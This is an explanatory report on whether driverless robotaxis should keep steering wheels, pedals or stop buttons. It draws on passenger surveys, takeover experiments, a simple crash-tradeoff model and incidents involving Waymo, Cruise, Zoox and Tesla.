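Recent surveys offer little evidence that passengers prefer cars without controls, a preference companies could cite to justify removing them. But the surveys mostly ask about cars without drivers, which is a different question.

*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) describes the largest poll cited here, a Pew Research Center survey. YouGov ran smaller polls in Britain and the United States (the latter in *Driverless Cars*, 2026) that asked whether people would choose to ride in a driverless car. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules, commissioned a poll about sharing the road with driverless cars.

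| Sample | What the pollster asked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | How comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car | 71% not too or not at all comfortable, 7% extremely or very | Bishop |
| 1,112 US adult citizens, May 2026 | Whether they would personally want to ride in one, given the opportunity | 55% probably or definitely not, 32% probably or definitely | YouGov |
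| 1,000 British adults, October 2025 | Which taxi they would choose at equal cost and convenience | 85% a human driver, 6% driverless | YouGov |
| 2,023 US adults, March 2026 | Whether driverless cars on the road concern them | 81% concerned | Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety |

None of these questions mentions a steering wheel or brake pedal. Respondents may have pictured a Waymo with both, so their answers cannot show how many people object to losing the controls.

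Older surveys did ask about manual controls. In a University of Michigan survey of 505 licensed drivers, 96.2 percent wanted a steering wheel and pedals, or equivalent controls, in any self-driving vehicle (Fortune, 2015). Hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car by then, so those drivers were judging something they had never tried. In a later poll of 1,005 adults for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, three in four said they would be uncomfortable with carmakers disabling the controls without federal approval (FleetOwner). They may have objected to the lack of approval as much as to the loss of the controls.

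Experience seems to make a large difference. In the Pew survey, 40 percent of people who had taken a driverless ride were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5 percent of those who had not. Companies can reasonably hope that the public will get used to robotaxis, as it did to elevators without attendants. But keen people probably try them first, so the ride itself may not explain the whole gap. The 40 percent figure is also less certain than the size of the survey suggests, because only 5 percent of adults had taken a ride.

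When YouGov asked Americans about the advantages of a driverless taxi, 45 percent chose not having to tip, 40 percent chose availability at all hours and 34 percent chose the lack of social interaction. A robotaxi with a steering wheel also offers all three. The disadvantages they chose are more relevant to an override, with 59 percent choosing technical malfunctions and 53 percent choosing difficulty in handling unexpected situations.

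When riders talk about control, they often mean control of the cabin. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), users liked being able to set the temperature by voice and speak freely without a driver listening. One said robotaxis felt "more rational" than drivers who get angry in traffic. Riders like these may not miss a brake pedal until something goes wrong.

Face-to-face seats may appeal most to groups who already know each other. The University of Texas at Austin found that about one in four Americans would be comfortable riding alone in an automated vehicle, but only about one in six would be comfortable sharing one with strangers.

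### Passengers who cannot drive

A blind passenger cannot use a steering wheel, and someone who cannot move her legs may be unable to use a pedal. A company that removes both controls takes nothing useful from these passengers and may make the cabin easier to enter. The National Federation of the Blind joined industry groups in a U.S. Chamber of Commerce letter urging the Department of Transportation to support automated vehicles, partly for accessibility.

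Waymo's Ojai has braille, screen-reader compatibility, support handles and a low step, and it still has a steering wheel. Disabled riders also need some way to stop a car that is behaving dangerously. A blind passenger may notice smoke or hear someone shouting outside before the computer responds. A voice command or a button marked in braille would help her more than a pedal, so her needs are a reason to provide better controls as well as fewer conventional ones.

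Some people who cannot drive for other reasons can still press a brake, including teenagers without a licence and many older people who have given up driving. Companies often promise to help these older people, but older people are not, so far, the most eager customers. In YouGov's American poll, 47 percent of people aged 65 and over were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. YouGov broke down its results by age, income and region, among other things, but not by disability. A national average also does not show how valuable a robotaxi could be to the minority who have no other way to travel alone.

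### A little control makes people more willing

Experiments on forecasting suggest that companies might attract more customers by keeping some form of override. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict high school students' scores on a maths test. Participants earned more money for accurate predictions and could rely on a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

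When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them, only 32 percent chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it. When another group could overrule the model on half of the students, 73 percent chose it. People who could make changes also predicted more accurately, mainly because more of them used the model.

In a second experiment with 816 people, the amount of control hardly mattered. When people could not change the model's forecasts, 47 percent chose to use it. That rose to 71 percent when they could adjust the forecasts by 10 percentiles, and to 68 percent when they could adjust them by only 2. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found the same general effect when 280 people predicted bicycle rentals. Showing people how the model worked had a smaller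 effect, which was not statistically significant.

If passengers behave similarly, a modest control such as a stop button might reassure them almost as much as a full set of pedals. If robotaxis are safer than human drivers and more people ride in them because of the button, it could prevent more deaths than it causes, even if passengers usually press it at the wrong moment. A company that wanted as many riders as possible would have a commercial reason to keep the button.

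Using a forecast is very different from riding in a car, though. The participants risked only a few dollars, had time to think and could not injure anybody. They also had to choose whether to use the model, while a passenger may take whichever taxi arrives first. Dietvorst and colleagues limited how far people could change a forecast, so a bad adjustment did little damage, but a passenger who brakes hard on a busy road could cause a collision.

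## Experiments on whether a human override makes automation safer

A passenger who brakes at the wrong moment can cause a crash that the computer would have avoided. If this happens often, a company has a good safety reason to leave out the brake pedal, even if keeping it would cost nothing. Google made this argument to NHTSA in 2015. It combines four claims: people who are not driving stop watching the road, they take over slowly and badly, some take over when nothing is wrong, and the computer would have done better without them.

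Researchers have tested these claims mainly on people in the driver's seat of a simulator or test car. Experiments that give a robotaxi passenger a brake or a stop button are hard to find, so conclusions about passengers depend largely on how well the results for drivers apply to them.

### The trouble with watching a machine

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers install automatic controls because the controls do the job better than a human operator, but then ask the operator to check that they are working and take over if they are not. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

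Even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Manual skills also fade without practice. An operator who has not been running the process doesn't know what it has been doing, so some operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take over. A passenger in an autonomous vehicle who looks up from her phone may have two seconds to understand the situation and take over.

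Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are easy and cheap to shut down, but did not conclude that engineers should simply remove the operator. Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build it if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. The advice about shutting down fits a robotaxi quite well, since it can usually stop, unlike an aircraft in flight. But an automatic shutdown depends on the computer detecting the fault, and a robotaxi that has not detected a flooded street will not stop for it. Bainbridge also warned that automatic controls can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is out of control.

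*The ironies of human factors* (2025) takes up Bainbridge's idea and argues that engineers treat human variability as a liability, when it is an asset that makes their procedures and automation work at all. A passenger who spots the water is an example, although one example does not show how often passengers would help.

Test-track experiments give some idea of how often drivers take over when automation fails. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes, until the car ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Although the researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and reminded them to supervise it, 21 of 76 crashed while looking straight at the object, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

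*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* also covers 76 drivers and may draw on the same drives. It reports that only people with high trust in the automation crashed. Some never put their hands on the wheel, and requiring them to made no difference.

These results suggest that human supervisors can't be relied on to catch every error, but also that most drivers avoided an obstacle the automation would have hit. A safeguard that works most of the time would be well worth having if it did no harm the rest of the time. But robotaxi passengers would probably do worse than these drivers, because nobody has asked them to watch the road.

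### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to respond to an alert or a critical event by braking, steering or pressing a button. A car going 25 mph travels about 100 feet in that time. The averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

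Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds to the time people needed to take over. Having their eyes closed added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested this. People were a second faster the second time they had to take over. A robotaxi passenger holding a phone in her first emergency would have two of these disadvantages.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, also found that a minority of drivers take much longer than average to take over. Across the experiments it compares, the recommended time for drivers to take over ranges from 5 to 15 seconds. In most of those experiments, drivers began to respond within two or three seconds, so most of the recommended time is for working out what to do and doing it safely.

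Drivers in these studies usually got an alert. Zhang and colleagues estimate that going without one adds about 0.58 seconds to takeover time. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports a much larger effect, with alerts cutting takeover times by 64.7 percent. A computer that has missed a danger will not alert the passenger who needs to override it.

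Slow reactions therefore rule out most last-second rescues, such as braking for a child who runs into the road. They matter much less for dangers that develop slowly. If a car is going 25 mph and a passenger notices a flooded street 100 yards ahead, she has about eight seconds before the car reaches it. She might have longer to respond to smoke or a police cordon.

### Drivers who intervene when nothing is wrong

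The experiment closest to removing controls comes from a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, put 56 people in a moving-base simulator of a self-driving car on a highway. Twice, the car met an obstacle and announced that it would stop, once in its own lane and once on the shoulder. It could make either stop safely without help. One group could override the car. For the other, Karakaya disconnected the pedals but left the steering wheel connected, so a driver could still change the car's path by turning the wheel hard.

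About 64 percent of the participants intervened in at least one of the two stops. Blocking the pedals had no significant effect on whether they did. Most who intervened wanted to go around the obstacle instead of stopping behind it, so they pulled out to the left, and some failed to notice traffic coming up from behind. There were four accidents among the roughly 36 people who intervened. The simulated automation made no mistakes, so there would have been no accidents if nobody had intervened.

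This is good evidence that drivers can turn a safe stop into a crash. But the crashes happened when drivers steered into another lane, which a passenger with only a brake could not do. Dangerous events were also more common in the group without working pedals, perhaps because those drivers could swerve but not slow down. Karakaya concluded that a company that wants to block drivers has to disconnect the wheel as well as the pedals.

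In a follow-up with 36 people, about 73 percent intervened. A display that recommended a safer action did not stop them from intervening, but it reduced the share who tried to move left even when that lane was occupied from 70 to 21 percent. Karakaya recommended a compromise in which the car gives the driver five seconds to take over if the left lane is clear, then blocks the controls if it can.

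Drivers behaved very differently on a real test track. *Do you trust me?* (Britten, Johns and colleagues, 2023), a study by Virginia Tech and Ford, put 36 people at the wheel of a car that appeared to drive itself. An experimenter was actually driving it from the back seat with a second set of controls. After about two hours on public roads, the car went to a test track and either braked or swerved at about 45 mph to avoid a cardboard box. Of the 34 people with usable video, 11 reached for the controls but only two took over, both safely.

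With so few people, the true rate of intervention could be from under 1 percent to about 20 percent. The car also manoeuvred fairly gently, and participants knew that an experimenter in the back could take control, which may have reassured them. Still, the result suggests that drivers may not intervene once they are used to the car, so Karakaya's 64 percent may not hold for people in general.

Trust also seems to affect whether drivers take over during harder braking. *Driver-initiated take-overs during critical braking maneuvers in automated driving* (Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring, 2022) reports two simulator studies with 100 people. Nobody asked the drivers to take over, but some did, more often when they distrusted the automation or the car was very close to the one ahead. Britten and colleagues give the rate as 15.7 to 25.5 percent. They also cite an earlier simulator study in which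 drivers who took over during critical braking tended to slow down too sharply or change lanes unnecessarily. A passenger with a brake pedal could still slow down too sharply, so removing the steering wheel does not remove all the danger.

Takeovers in the middle of a swerve went badly as well. In *What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control*, Roche, Becker and Thüring (2022) used a sound to tell 60 people when to take over. The participants reacted fast but braked and steered more than necessary, which increased the risk of leaving the lane or crashing. Because the researchers told them to intervene, the experiment measures how badly a takeover can go but not how often people would choose one.

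On the test track, drivers who trust the car too much fail to intervene when needed, while in the simulator, drivers who trust it too little interfere with it. A company therefore cannot fix both problems just by making passengers more confident.

### Experiments in which the automation cannot fail

Karakaya, Becker and colleagues, and Britten and colleagues all studied what people do while a car handles a hazard correctly. This is the right way to measure needless interventions. But if the automation never fails, people have no failures to correct, so such an experiment can only show that an override does harm or makes no difference. It cannot test whether the computer does better alone, because the researcher has already assumed that it does.

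The experiments with the garbage bag and the stationary car have the opposite bias. The automation always failed at the crucial moment, so intervening could only help. To compare the two effects, researchers would need to mix correct manoeuvres and failures in roughly the proportions found on real roads. Simulator sessions are too short for this, since driving a million miles at 25 mph takes 40,000 hours and a session lasts an hour or two. Researchers therefore have to stage the event, and they learn how people respond to it but not how often it happens.

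Simulators are also limited because nobody can get hurt in one, so participants may take risks that they would avoid in a real car, or react with less urgency. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Liang and colleagues report that 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers took about 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the average in the mostly simulated studies. Those drivers may have been more practised than ordinary participants, so simulation may not explain the whole difference.

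### Passengers are not drivers

Most participants in these experiments could drive, sat behind a wheel and had received some instruction, but a robotaxi has to carry people who have never driven. *Highly automated driving* reports that working memory best predicted a successful takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. This supports removing the steering wheel from a robotaxi. It is less clear that a passenger needs driving experience to press a brake, particularly when there is plenty of time.

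Research on passengers has mostly been about whether they enjoy the ride. *A Wizard-of-Oz Shuttle as an Experimental Platform for Research* describes trials of automated shuttles that ran at no more than 25 km/h with an operator on board who could take control. In one trial, measurements of brain activity suggested that passengers were relaxed, but they said in interviews that they preferred to have the operator there. They apparently valued an override that somebody else controlled, but the trials do not show what they would have done with one of their own.

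In *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal*, older people took six journeys in a simulated self-driving car. When the car made a planned stop and let them choose whether to continue or end the journey, everybody continued. This is only weak evidence that passengers wouldn't end trips for no reason, because choosing what to do in a parked car is very different from deciding whether to stop a moving one.

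Another worry is that a frightened passenger might hit the accelerator when she means to brake, as drivers sometimes do. She can only make that mistake in a car with both pedals. Crash records of pedal errors come from ordinary cars, so they are a reason to remove the accelerator, not the brake. US standards do not require an accelerator anyway. A passenger could still rest her foot on a lone brake pedal by accident, though a cover would make that less likely.

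Experiments on overruling algorithms provide only limited evidence on whether an override makes automation safer. In the forecasting studies by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, accuracy rose mainly because people were more willing to use the model, so the gain is poor evidence that their corrections helped. If a stop button similarly persuaded people to take a robotaxi instead of driving, comparing crashes per mile with and without the button would not capture that benefit.

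### When a control prevents more crashes than it causes

A simple model shows what researchers would need to measure. Let *f* be the number of failures per million miles that would cause a crash and that an occupant could notice. Let *s* be the share of those that she prevents by using the control. Let *m* be the number of needless interventions per million miles, and *h* the share of those that cause a crash. If all the crashes are equally severe, the control reduces crashes when:

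*f* × *s* > *m* × *h*

The numbers in the table are invented. They compare a car that has a steering wheel and pedals with one that has only a button for requesting a stop.

| Per million miles | Wheel and pedals | Stop request |
|---|---|---|
| Noticeable failures that would cause a crash (*f*) | 2 | 2 |
| Share the occupant prevents (*s*) | 25% | 20% |
| Needless interventions (*m*) | 40 | 60 |
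| Share of those that cause a crash (*h*) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Crashes prevented (*f* × *s*) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Crashes caused (*m* × *h*) | 2.0 | 0.3 |

With these numbers, the wheel and pedals add 1.5 crashes per million miles, while the stop-request button prevents a net 0.1. The button does better because a needless press rarely causes harm, even though passengers press it more often and rescue fewer cars with it.

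Small changes can reverse either result. If better software halves the number of failures, the stop request prevents 0.2 crashes and still causes 0.3, so the car would be safer without it. The argument for removing controls therefore gets stronger as the automation improves, unless needless interventions also become rarer or less harmful. Severity can matter just as much. If a needless intervention usually ends in a minor bump from behind, while the failures that passengers catch would have caused crashes five times as serious, the wheel and pedals prevent the equivalent of 2.5 minor crashes and cause 2, so they are worth keeping.

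None of the four quantities seems to have a published estimate for robotaxi passengers. Crash reports give a rough idea of how often the software fails, but not of how many failures a passenger could have noticed in time. A company whose cars have a stop button can count how often passengers press it, and could check afterwards whether they had a good reason and whether anyone ran into the car. Estimating *s* would be harder, since somebody has to judge what the car would have done if the passenger hadn't intervened. Replaying the recorded trip in simulation might help.

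In Karakaya's experiment, about 36 drivers with a full set of controls intervened and four of them had accidents, which gives a rough value for *h* of 11 percent. These drivers were steering around an obstacle on a busy simulated highway, which is close to the worst case. *h* could be far lower for a passenger braking on a quiet street at 25 mph, but a company that never fits a brake pedal can't measure that with its own fleet.

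### Asking the car to stop

A passenger who presses a stop-request button cannot swerve into the next lane or brake too sharply, because the automated driving system (ADS) still controls the steering and braking. Swerving and braking too sharply were the main ways people caused problems in the experiments. The results are therefore evidence against giving untrained people a steering wheel or even a pedal, but they provide little evidence against giving them a stop-request button.

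A needless stop can still be dangerous, depending on where the car stops. In another of Karakaya's simulator studies, 35 people drove near automated cars that had met an obstacle. They coped best when the automated car stopped on the shoulder and worst when it stopped in its own lane, which was harder for them to deal with than a sudden swerve to the left. A button that makes the car halt immediately on a fast road could therefore have a fairly high *h*, while one that lets the car find a safe place to pull over would take longer to deal with a real emergency.

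The opposite risk is that passengers hesitate to use the override. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that people avoid emergency stop buttons because stopping is costly and restarting takes time. It proposes a control that briefly interrupts the automation, after which either the person or the system can resume. In a robotaxi, this might be a button that slows the car while the passenger and a remote employee work out whether anything is wrong. Passengers would probably press it sooner than a button that ends the trip. They would also press it more often without good reason, but slowing down for a few seconds should seldom cause a crash.

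Unlike a pedal connected directly to the brakes, a stop button relies on the automation to carry out the request. The button would help a passenger whose car is driving normally towards a flood it has not detected. But if the software has frozen or no longer controls the brakes, the button may do nothing unless the manufacturer has given it a separate connection to them.

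## Driverless cars on the road: when a person had to step in

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, far more than any simulator study could cover. Companies have to report crashes, but they publish much less about the times a car got stuck and someone had to come and move it, which is when a steering wheel has mattered most.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

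The longest record is Waymo's own, which compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, provides an outside check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates.

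| Type of crash | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | Waymo |
| Any reported injury | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | Waymo |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 271.3 million | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | Waymo |
| Worth reporting to the police | About 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | Smart Cities Dive |

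Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward to account for crashes that drivers never report, using a national estimate that may not fit the cities where it operates. Teoh and colleagues avoid that estimate, but had to judge from short and often redacted descriptions whether a crash was serious enough to count. Neither comparison covers freeways. Still, the two methods are quite different, and by both of them Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do.

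Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Empty cars also lower the injury figures by putting fewer people at risk, which is a real benefit but doesn't reflect better driving. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's driverless crashes had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, calculates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often someone is injured.

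Jang also reports that in the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. Abrupt braking by the driverless cars is unlikely to explain much of this imbalance, because Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often than human drivers.

### Why these figures say little about pedals

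Waymo's cars have a steering wheel and pedals, so its crash record measures the software and not the effect of removing the controls.

Waymo's low crash rate probably owes very little to passengers intervening, because Waymo tells them to keep their hands off the wheel and drives many of its miles with no passenger at all. A company could therefore reasonably argue that removing a control that nobody uses while the car is moving would not cause more crashes.

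The argument omits people who use the wheel after the car has stopped. Police officers, firefighters and Waymo staff have all driven Waymo's cars away by hand. Crash rates do not include cars that block a fire engine without hitting it.

No comparable rate exists for cars without a steering wheel. Teoh and colleagues found ten police-reportable Zoox crashes but had no mileage data to calculate a crash rate. They could use only Waymo's crashes in their comparison because only Waymo published enough mileage data.

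### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise. The Bolt braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging likely injured her further.

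The Bolt had a wheel and pedals, but nobody was in it to use them. A passenger would have had about two seconds to step in, the time a car takes to cover 20 feet at 7 mph, and drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average to respond. The passenger would also have had to realise that someone was under the car.

The fallback caused the harm here. Pulling over is usually a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but after hitting a person the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month to change how they responded to a collision. That was a better remedy than adding a pedal, because it also protects pedestrians when no one is in the car.

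### The passenger who went in circles

In late 2024, Mike Johns was on his way to catch a flight in Arizona when his Waymo began circling a car park. He phoned the company and filmed the call. The employee could not simply take over the car, and asked him to open the app. Johns counted eight circuits. Waymo later said that the delay lasted about five minutes and that a software update had fixed the problem.

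This is the clearest example of a passenger who knew something was wrong and had plenty of time to act. The car had a brake pedal, but Johns was in the back seat and couldn't reach it. With a pedal within reach, he could have stopped the car and got out within seconds. A stop button would have worked just as well, because the car was responding normally to its software and was in no danger of crashing. To get to the airport, though, he would have needed a steering wheel and permission to use it.

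### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), the company said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals. But from about 5 pm, requests came in faster than employees could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm.

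At a public meeting in January, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that they had stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of those stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

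Waymo pointed out that the total includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as traffic jams. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says "over 1500" robotaxis stalled that same night, which seems to confuse stops with cars. It also counts at least 63 manual retrievals.

The city's records show what some of the delays meant for emergency crews. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three incidents:

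- **The substation.** Firefighters arrived at 2:20 pm to find a Waymo in the way. They had to move it to make room for other crews.
- **An ambulance.** A crew set out at 5:14 pm and met a disabled Waymo. City staff called the company's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when help would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- **A building fire.** A Waymo blocked Grant Avenue and held up a fire crew. A dispatcher was still on hold with the company 21 minutes after the city had first warned robotaxi operators to avoid the area.

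Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the line. One employee spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

A brake pedal would not have helped in any of the three incidents because the cars had already stopped. At the substation, a steering wheel let firefighters drive the car away. SFMTA lists at least four incidents that night in which first responders moved a car, while Waymo knew of two. The car that delayed the ambulance also had a steering wheel, but a wheel helps only if somebody at the scene is free to use it and knows how to switch off the automation.

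The power cut also showed that remote assistance can fall behind when many cars need help at once. Waymo told Axios in March 2026 that about 70 remote employees were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be plenty when cars need help at different times. Passengers with working controls would not have had to wait for remote help during the power cut, although many of the cars may have been empty and some passengers cannot drive.

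Waymo chose to fix the problem with software. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals spike. If these changes work, they will also help empty cars, which passenger controls could not do.

### When police and firefighters take the wheel

When a robotaxi is in their way, San Francisco firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals, according to SFMTA. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away, but each of these steps takes someone away from the emergency.

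In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer, in contact with Waymo, needed nearly a minute to disengage the automation and drive the car into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences. If the car had lacked a steering wheel, the officer would have had to wait for the company to move it or find some way to push it.

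Other cases took longer. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* describes a woman who sat behind two stationary Waymos for 50 minutes before she called the police. Austin's log of problems with several companies' self-driving cars reached 230 entries between 2023 and March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The entries include collisions, near misses, and cars that blocked traffic or ignored police directions.

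A steering wheel would not help in every breakdown. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed a tow, so nobody could have driven them away. Another Waymo drove over a lit firework with passengers on board. Nobody was hurt, but a passenger who saw it in time might have wanted a way to brake.

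The wheel also has commercial value, because when a police officer moves a stuck car, the company doesn't have to send its own staff as quickly or employ as many of them. TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* found at least six cases in which Waymo relied on first responders, although it has its own roadside team. In Redwood City, a Waymo employee wanted officers to drive the car away and arrange other transport for its passenger.

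According to Futurism, Waymo says that first responders asked to be able to move its cars and that it does not want this to become the default. At a hearing in March, San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied on first responders too much. If Waymo removed the steering wheel, it would lose this free help and have to improve its own recovery service. That could be good for firefighters if the service were fast, but very bad if a dispatcher still had to wait on hold for 53 minutes.

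### What the filings count

California is the best source of regular counts of stalled robotaxis. Under reporting rules the state adopted in 2024, larger operators must file data on each "stoppage event". CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* describes these as cases where a car is stationary when it should be moving. The formal definition covers stops of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

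Waymo claims confidentiality for its routine stoppage figures, so the numbers from the power cut are an exception. San Francisco complained that even the city could not see how long the cars had stopped or where. When city supervisors asked in March how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, Waymo declined to say. There is therefore no public average for how long it takes to recover a robotaxi, with or without a steering wheel.

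Zoox's filings contain slightly more information. Platform Aeronaut, a website that indexes the California reports, lists 935 driverless stoppage entries and 50,433 driverless trip entries for April to June 2026. That is one stoppage for every 54 trips, but the figure is rough because nobody has checked the entries one by one and some of the trips may not have been completed. Waymo's warning about its own data also applies, since a car may stop for two minutes in traffic and then drive on without help.

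| | Waymo | Zoox robotaxi | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel and pedals | Yes | No | No |
| Scale | More than 4.2 million trips in California, April to June 2026 | About 36,000 trips over the same period | Paid rides began in September 2026 |
| Crash rate against human drivers | 68% lower in the IIHS study | No published mileage for the study period | Too new |
| Stoppages | 1,593 during one power cut, routine figures confidential | 935 entries in three months | No comparable figure |
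| Physical recoveries | At least 63 during the power cut | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

Federal filings cover crashes but not ordinary stalls, though they offer some evidence about recoveries. Jang counts 791 crashes up to August 2026 in which only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. The automated cars were usually the ones that got hit, often while stationary, so damage alone does not explain the difference. Jang attributes it to fleet operators collecting any car that cannot resume driving itself. A robotaxi can need a tow because of a broken sensor that might not stop a person from driving home.

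Most of those cars had a steering wheel, so having one evidently does not eliminate the need for towing. If the car is still fit to drive, a steering wheel gives the recovery crew the option of driving it instead.

### Zoox's recalls and Tesla's crash reports

Zoox has recalled its software several times over the kinds of failure a passenger in a car without controls might face. In March 2025, it recalled vehicles that could brake hard without warning, after two motorcyclists ran into the back of them. In December 2025, it recalled cars that could cross the centre line near junctions. The July 2026 recall over heavy smoke also involved how the car perceived its surroundings.

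A brake pedal would not have prevented the hard braking, and pressing it would have made the braking worse. A pedal might help a passenger whose car is heading into smoke. It might also help when a car is on the wrong side of the road, but stopping there is not obviously safer than letting the computer steer back. Passengers in a Zoox also face each other, so half of them are looking away from the road ahead.

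Zoox issued a recall in May 2025 after a crash that resembled the Cruise one. An electric scooter rider ran into an empty Zoox that had braked at a junction in San Francisco, and fell beside it. The car then started moving again to finish its turn. It did not touch the rider a second time, but both companies had now built cars that could move off with an injured person next to or under them. The steering wheel in the Cruise car, which the Zoox lacked, made no difference because nobody was inside either car.

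Tesla's crash reports are less informative because the company blacked out the descriptions, which could have shown how often a person in the car managed to intervene. Electrek counted 14 crashes of Tesla robotaxis in Austin in federal filings up to January 2026. All involved Model Ys, which have a wheel and pedals, and most had an employee on board to supervise. The federal data that Jang analysed end in August 2026, just before the Cybercab began carrying paying passengers.

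### The door as a hidden manual control

In most of these cases, the control was missing or out of reach. Electronic car doors show what can happen when a company keeps a manual backup but makes it hard to find.

Many newer cars, including Teslas, have electric door latches that open at the press of a button. If a crash or a flat battery cuts the power, the button may stop working and the occupant has to use a separate mechanical release. In the front of a Tesla Model Y, the release is a lever near the window switches. In the back, it is a cable under a cover in the door pocket, though some cars have no rear release. A passenger who has never read the manual is unlikely to find the cable in a dark car filling with smoke.

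In December 2025, Bloomberg News linked at least 15 deaths over about a decade to crashes in which occupants or rescuers could not open the doors of a burning Tesla. Some of those people might have died even if the doors had opened, because the crash may have injured them too badly to escape, but a minute's delay in a fire can easily be fatal.

NHTSA opened an inquiry in September 2025 into about 174,000 Tesla Model Ys from the 2021 model year. Parents had reported that the outside door handles stopped working when the battery ran low, sometimes with a child inside, and four had broken a window to get in. The agency noted that the cars had manual releases inside but a child might not be able to use them. In December it began reviewing a petition about roughly 179,000 Model 3s, whose emergency releases the petitioner described as hidden and unlabelled.

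China went further and changed its design rules to require a mechanical release on the inside and outside of each passenger door, with signs inside showing how to open the door. The rules apply to new car models from January 2027, and models that already had approval have until 2029 to comply. The rules allow electric latches as long as a manual control still works when they fail.

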